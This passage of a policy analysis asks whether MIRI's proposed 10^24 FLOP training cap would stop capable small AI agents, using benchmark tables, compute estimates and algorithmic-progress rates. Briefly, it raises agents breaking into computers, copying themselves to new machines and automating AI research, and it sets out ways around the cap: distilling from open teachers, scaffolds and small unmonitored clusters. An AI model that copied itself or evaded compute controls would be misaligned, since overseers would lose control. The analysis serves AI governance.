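The newer model has about a twentieth of the parameters but took more than five times the compute to train. The fall in parameter counts therefore overstates how much easier it has become to train a working agent.

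The compute needed has still fallen, though by less than the size:

| Benchmark and score | Period | Fall in total parameters | Fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 18% | October 2024 to September 2025 | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified, 25% | October 2024 to September 2025 | 18-fold | 9-fold |
| OSWorld-Verified, 45% | 2025 to January 2026 | 9-fold | 4.5-fold |
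| SWE-bench Verified, 60% | April to September 2026 | 7.5-fold | None |

The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score seems to have fallen between twofold and ninefold in about a year. It shows no sign of falling at a score of 60%, but the two models compared there are only five months apart, and the newer one's token count is a guess. The higher OSWorld scores don't resolve this, because their compute figures all assume the same number of tokens and so reflect only the change in active parameters.

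Mini-coder-1.7b, produced in 2025, fixes nearly a fifth of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training it took about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, only slightly more than training GPT-3, a 2020 model that could not write a tool call in the right format even after a reminder.

These figures leave out the compute that went into other models. Mini-coder-1.7b learned from a teacher that took at least $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train by the same rule. Adding this to the student's own compute gives about $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than the 7-billion-parameter model of 2024 took, so the fall at 18% disappears if the teacher's compute counts. But one teacher can train any number of students, and someone who downloads a finished teacher doesn't have to repeat its training.

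Agent training itself uses very little compute. FrogNano's reinforcement learning consisted of five rounds of 200 updates, with 256 attempts per update, or 256,000 attempts. If each attempt filled a context of 131,000 tokens, the limit in the evaluations, that would be about 34 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, the total is at most

$$8 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.4 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP.}$$

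This is about 0.1% of the pre-training estimate. The calculation leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute at this length, and the work of writing and testing tasks. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be under 1%. A rule based only on training compute would therefore barely reflect a step that raised the model's score by more than 20 points.

### Performance outside the training domain

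A small agent could score highly by learning the particular applications and task types in a benchmark, without becoming generally competent. The results on longer tasks suggest that some of these agents did this. The table comes from the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, except for GPT-5.5's score on the shorter tasks, which comes from *UI-Mate*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed |
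|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 9B | 70.8% | 0.0% |
| MAI-Gym-9B | 9B | 76.2% | 3.7% |
| NorthCUA-Nano | 9B | 78.9% | 13.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 27B | 80.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 78.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 83.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not published | 86.0% | 36.1% |

UI-Venus-2-27B is within three points of Claude Opus 5 on the shorter tasks but completes less than a tenth as many of the longer ones. Compounding errors could explain part of this gap. But NorthCUA-Nano, which has 9 billion parameters, matches GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks, so a model of that size doesn't necessarily fail at long tasks. Before it was trained on long workflows, it completed only 0.9% of them.

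Unfamiliar software causes larger drops. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a new set of desktop tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 5.7% of them, compared with a reported 52.3% on OSWorld, and EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the new tasks, so most of them were feasible for a good agent.

Large models lose less when the software changes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 applications, compared with OSWorld's 13, and many unfamiliar versions of Linux. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of its tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. That is a relative drop of about 9%, whereas smaller models lost at least three quarters of their successes in *OpenComputer*. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different tasks.

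Leading models also perform unevenly across operating systems. In *OS-Omni* (2026), three of them did better than people on Linux, while the best result on macOS was almost 26 points below the human average. Some of the apparent weakness of small agents comes from a shortage of training data for certain systems, which affects large models too.

Specialised training can carry over to new systems. CUA-Master-27B scored 13 to 16 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B on three tests on Windows and Mac computers, according to *CUA-Master* (2026). With 27 billion parameters, it may have more general ability to build on than the 8-billion-parameter agents that did so badly in *OpenComputer*, but it is also a newer model with newer training. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

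The evidence for transfer is better in coding. FrogNano trained mostly on Python projects, with bug fixes the largest category of tasks in every round. But it fixed 47.3% of the security flaws in a benchmark that also covers JavaScript and Go, and completed 31.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which include system administration and scientific computing. These tasks still consist of reading files, running commands and editing text. Kim and colleagues did not test the model as a general assistant, and they caution that the results may not hold for projects without reliable tests.

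About 91% of FrogNano's failures on SWE-bench Verified came from faulty reasoning, and only 7% from stopping too early. It often fixed the wrong part of the program or misread the request, for example by taking "−1 hour 30 minutes" to mean −60 + 30 minutes. With good training and a suitable scaffold, a 4-billion-parameter model therefore no longer fails mainly by failing to act, as the small models in AgentFloor and the bank often did, and its errors are closer to those of larger models.

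Ornith-1.5-9B also improved on Qwen3.5-9B outside coding, from 41.5% to 56.4% on a test of finding facts on the web and from 81.7% to 86.4% on graduate-level science questions. But its developer had also given it further general training, so this doesn't show that practice on coding tasks made it better at science. It fixed 70.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but solved only six of Couch's ten basic refactors in the language R, and compression of the model may partly explain the weaker result in R.

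Small models do poorly on tasks that spread across many applications, even when the models are not narrowly specialised. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents on 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, which they can operate through both the screen and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks perfectly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, completed 7.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed roughly a third as many as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yet survival8's *Qwen 3.5* (2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter model does slightly better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on graduate-level science questions. Small models have caught up with larger ones much more in answering hard questions than in doing unfamiliar work on a computer.

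## Whether a cap on training compute would keep models below the floor

SWE-TRACE-30B fixes 63.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and its pre-training used about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. One detailed proposal for a worldwide compute cap would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, so developers could still train new models like it. Whether this is a failure depends on the cap's purpose.

### Proposals for a cap

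The $10^{24}$ limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, and they think building it with current methods could lead to human extinction.

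| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform $10^{24}$, so training a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be impractical.

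The limit is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues didn't expect models under the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted some margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

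MIRI's May *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds. In a conference version that July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. The general idea appeared earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

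A much looser proposal from 2025 would ban training runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP, more than any model had used by then, and limit running systems to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. It relies on licensing and strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once.

The European Union's AI Act also sets a compute threshold, at $10^{25}$ FLOP, but developers may still train and sell general-purpose models above it. The Act presumes that these models pose systemic risks, so their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. About 30 models had passed the threshold by 2025, according to MIRI.

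Neither cap proposal relies on a competence floor for agents in general. The MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to stop AI development before models can automate AI research, and would let people keep using existing agents. The looser proposal is mainly meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. But the treaty does rely on a similar floor for the harder tasks of AI research, because it works only if no scaffold can turn a permitted model into an agent that does them well enough to produce much stronger successors.

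### Six claims the argument needs

Someone who wants to prevent agents by capping compute has to defend all of the following claims:

1. There is a competence floor for the agents in question.
2. Every model trained with less than a certain amount of compute is below that floor.
3. Governments could agree on a cap that low.
4. Scaffolds, extra computation at running time and groups of models can't lift a capped model over the floor.
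5. Better training methods won't bring the compute needed for a working agent below the cap.
6. People can't build the same agents from models that are already public.

### Agents that a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow

The 6 × N × D rule shows which models fit under the MIRI limit. The number of active parameters times the number of training tokens has to satisfy

$$N \times D \le \frac{10^{24}}{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}$$

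| Active parameters | Most training tokens allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 trillion |
| 3 billion | 56 trillion |
| 4 billion | 42 trillion |
| 9 billion | 19 trillion |
| 27 billion | 6.2 trillion |
| 49 billion | 3.4 trillion |

A developer could train a model with up to 4.6 billion active parameters on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3. A mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters in total.

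Several agents already work at this scale. An asterisk again marks estimates that assume Qwen3's token count.

| Agent | Active parameters | Pre-training compute ($10^{23}$ FLOP) | Under the limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7B | 3.7 | Yes | 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified |
| SWE-TRACE-30B | 3B | 6.5 | Yes | 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified |
| NorthCUA-Mini | 3B | 6.5* | Probably | 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified |
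| FrogNano | 4B | 8.6* | Probably | 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified |
| NorthCUA-Nano | 9B | 19* | Probably not | 78.9% on OSWorld-Verified |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 58* | Probably not | 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified |

FrogNano is close to the limit and would exceed it if its base model was trained on more than 42 trillion tokens, rather than the assumed 36 trillion. The rule also leaves out attention, so every figure is too low. SWE-TRACE-30B is a safer example because its token count comes from Alibaba and it is further below the limit.

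For fixing software issues that come with good tests, the cap is above the floor. It would have to be below $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to exclude a new SWE-TRACE-30B, and below $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to exclude a new mini-coder-1.7b. These figures are upper limits, so the cap might have to be lower still.

### Which agents have a floor

The clearest sign of a floor comes from the simulated bank, where models with 8 to 12 billion parameters almost never got as far as changing an account. But people who want a cap tend to worry about agents doing other tasks, such as breaking into computers, copying themselves to new machines or doing AI research. The experiments with very small models don't cover these tasks.

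The floor could be low for some attacks, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only a 1% success rate. FrogNano, which probably fits under the MIRI limit, repaired 47.3% of the security flaws in one benchmark. Repairing a flaw isn't the same as exploiting one, but both require understanding what is wrong with the code.

A high floor is more plausible for AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Models have improved a great deal since then, but METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations that leading models designed in its November 2026 tests were useful. If the best models do badly at this kind of work, small ones are unlikely to do it well. Other parts of AI research are closer to ordinary programming, though, and small models have improved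 quickly at that.

### Compute as a stand-in for competence

The cap fails if even one model trained within it can be turned into a working agent, even if many larger models cannot. Among similar models, training compute predicts ability fairly well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This suggests that models trained with far less than some level of compute will be poor agents, as long as developers keep using the same methods.

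Models from different years are much harder to compare by training compute. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released five years later. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

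Post-training data and stronger teachers can both make a model more capable while adding little to the compute that a cap counts. A legislature could count a teacher's compute towards its student's total. Mini-coder-1.7b and its teacher together used about $1.02 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just over the MIRI limit. The rule would be hard to enforce when the teacher is a public model, since anyone with a copy can generate training data from it in private.

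### A low cap and the models people already have

A cap of $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would limit an 8-billion-parameter model to 7.7 trillion training tokens, about a fifth of the number used for Qwen3 models. The cap would restrict new translation and question-answering models as well as agents, so governments might be reluctant to adopt it. Scher and colleagues admit that even their higher limit doesn't yet have the political support it would need.

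Some arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. START, signed in 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. The public might even give up less under a strict cap on AI training than the signatories gave up under those treaties, because people could keep using the models they already have.

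But this exemption also covers models that can act as agents. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so they fit on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

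Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from running these models, and propose a $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on further training to restrict how far anyone can improve them. But FrogNano shows that far less can be enough. Its reinforcement learning took at most about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the rough estimate in the last section, which is about a ninth of the amount at which the treaty begins to require approval and about one percent of the amount it bans. Even if the true figure were several times higher, someone could put an old 4-billion-parameter model through similar training without needing approval. The treaty's restrictions on research might keep new training methods from spreading, but this method is already public.

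A cap adopted today therefore couldn't remove the agents people can already build from open models. It could only affect agents that need a better model than any now public, and it becomes less useful with each strong open model released before it takes effect.

### Scaffolds and computation at running time

Scaffolds would stay legal under the MIRI treaty, because its definition of restricted methods excludes prompting and anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged. A permitted model could therefore perform better with a future scaffold than it did in a regulator's tests. Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, depended heavily on the scaffold.

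Capped models can also use more compute while they run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training can cut the compute needed to run a model to about a tenth. If this trade also works in reverse, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could compensate by using about 3 to 10 times as much compute on each task, which many users could afford.

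Extra computation at run time can make up for less training only within limits, and those limits are the best defence of a cap on this point. Repeated attempts require a reliable verifier, and voting works best when somebody has supplied the plan. Very large amounts of computation might overcome these limits, but would probably require a big cluster, which the treaty would already monitor.

Small clusters would be much harder to control. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on the current way of developing AI, in which better models need a lot of compute. They see reasoning models, which improve when they compute for longer, as an early sign that this may be changing.

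### How soon better methods overtake a fixed cap

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute that a given ability requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reviews the best-known estimate, which is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. By this estimate, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 2.7-fold each year, which means that it halved about every 8.4 months. The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 4.5 months to 14.3.

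Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the resulting rate as about sixfold per year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That estimate includes post-training, which most earlier ones leave out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. This rate is the most relevant one for a cap. It can be faster than the leading developers' rate of progress because followers can learn from a strong model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

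Suppose an ability takes $C$ FLOP of training today, the cap is $K$, and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year. A permitted training run can produce the ability after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

| Compute the ability needs today | Halves each year | Falls 2.7-fold | Falls 10-fold | Falls 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
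| 100 times the cap | 6.6 years | 4.7 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 10 years | 7.0 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about ten times as much compute to train as the MIRI treaty would allow. At Ho's rate, a developer could train an equally good model under the cap after a year. If the compute needed only halves each year, it would take a little over three years.

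The faster estimates are shaky. The MIRI analysis fitted a separate trend for each level of ability, and the estimated fall in compute ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to match the benchmark score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, would fall about 13-fold in a year. For the coding and computer-use agents in the last section, the compute needed to reach fairly low scores fell only 2-fold to 9-fold in about a year, so 20-fold is probably too fast for agents.

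A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains come from larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Some inventions help more as models grow, and this added benefit is counted as algorithmic progress. For example, switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which modern language models use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Under a fixed cap, gains from this source would stop.

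This is a serious objection to the short times in the table, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments used at most about $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the objection depends on extrapolating their results to $10^{23}$. The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Ho points out that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Some of the gains from better data come from stronger teacher models. A cap would prevent new ones, but the existing ones would remain available.

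A treaty body could lower the cap as dangerous models came to need less compute, but only up to a point. If the compute needed fell from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train such a model in 73 days instead of two years. After another tenfold fall, training would take about a week. The full hundredfold fall would happen within two years at Ho's rate, or in six to seven years if the compute needed halved every year. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers.

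### What a cap could still achieve

Even if a cap fails to exclude agents, it can delay more capable ones. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold per year. Suppose a developer's largest run is at the cap today, and better methods make training 2.7 times as efficient each year. Without the cap, the two trends multiply the developer's effective compute by 11 each year, so it would take 1.9 years to train a model that would need 100 times as much compute with today's methods. With the cap, it would take 4.7 years. If training instead becomes ten times as efficient each year, the times are 1.2 and 2 years, and the cap delays the model by less than ten months.

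The delay could be longer if new methods depend on large experiments. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Horizons that would otherwise grow tenfold per year would grow only about threefold. The model assumes that compute for experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. A cap on individual training runs might have less effect, because a developer could still run many small experiments.

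A cap can also make agents more expensive. Someone limited to weaker models may have to pay for more attempts, more checking or a larger cluster. Criminals with small budgets might give up on some attacks, although a government or a rich company could afford the extra cost.

A cap could be lowered over time. Under the MIRI treaty, a technical body would test new models and could propose lower limits at any time. In an emergency, its director could lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days, after which keeping them lower would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Waiting for the review conference, which meets every three years, would be risky. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed 8 times as much compute at the start. At Ho's rate, it would have needed 1,000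 times as much.

Limits on running models are harder to design. The looser proposal's limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second would hardly affect small agents. A model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, so the limit would allow nearly 17 billion tokens per second, enough to run a vast number of agents at once. A much lower limit might restrain large groups of agents, but one agent running on a few chips would still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before a model becomes dangerous enough to need such controls.

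The proposed treaty would also restrict research, because its drafters don't expect a cap to work for long otherwise. They assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, and note that a single invention can reduce it by far more. By one estimate, the transformer reduced it 7.2-fold. The treaty would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on AI chips, and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, but not on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

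Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, so inspectors could interview them and governments could protect whistleblowers. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that automated research could also make compute requirements fall faster. A cap is therefore most useful if governments adopt it before AI systems can do this research and use the extra time to get the other controls working.
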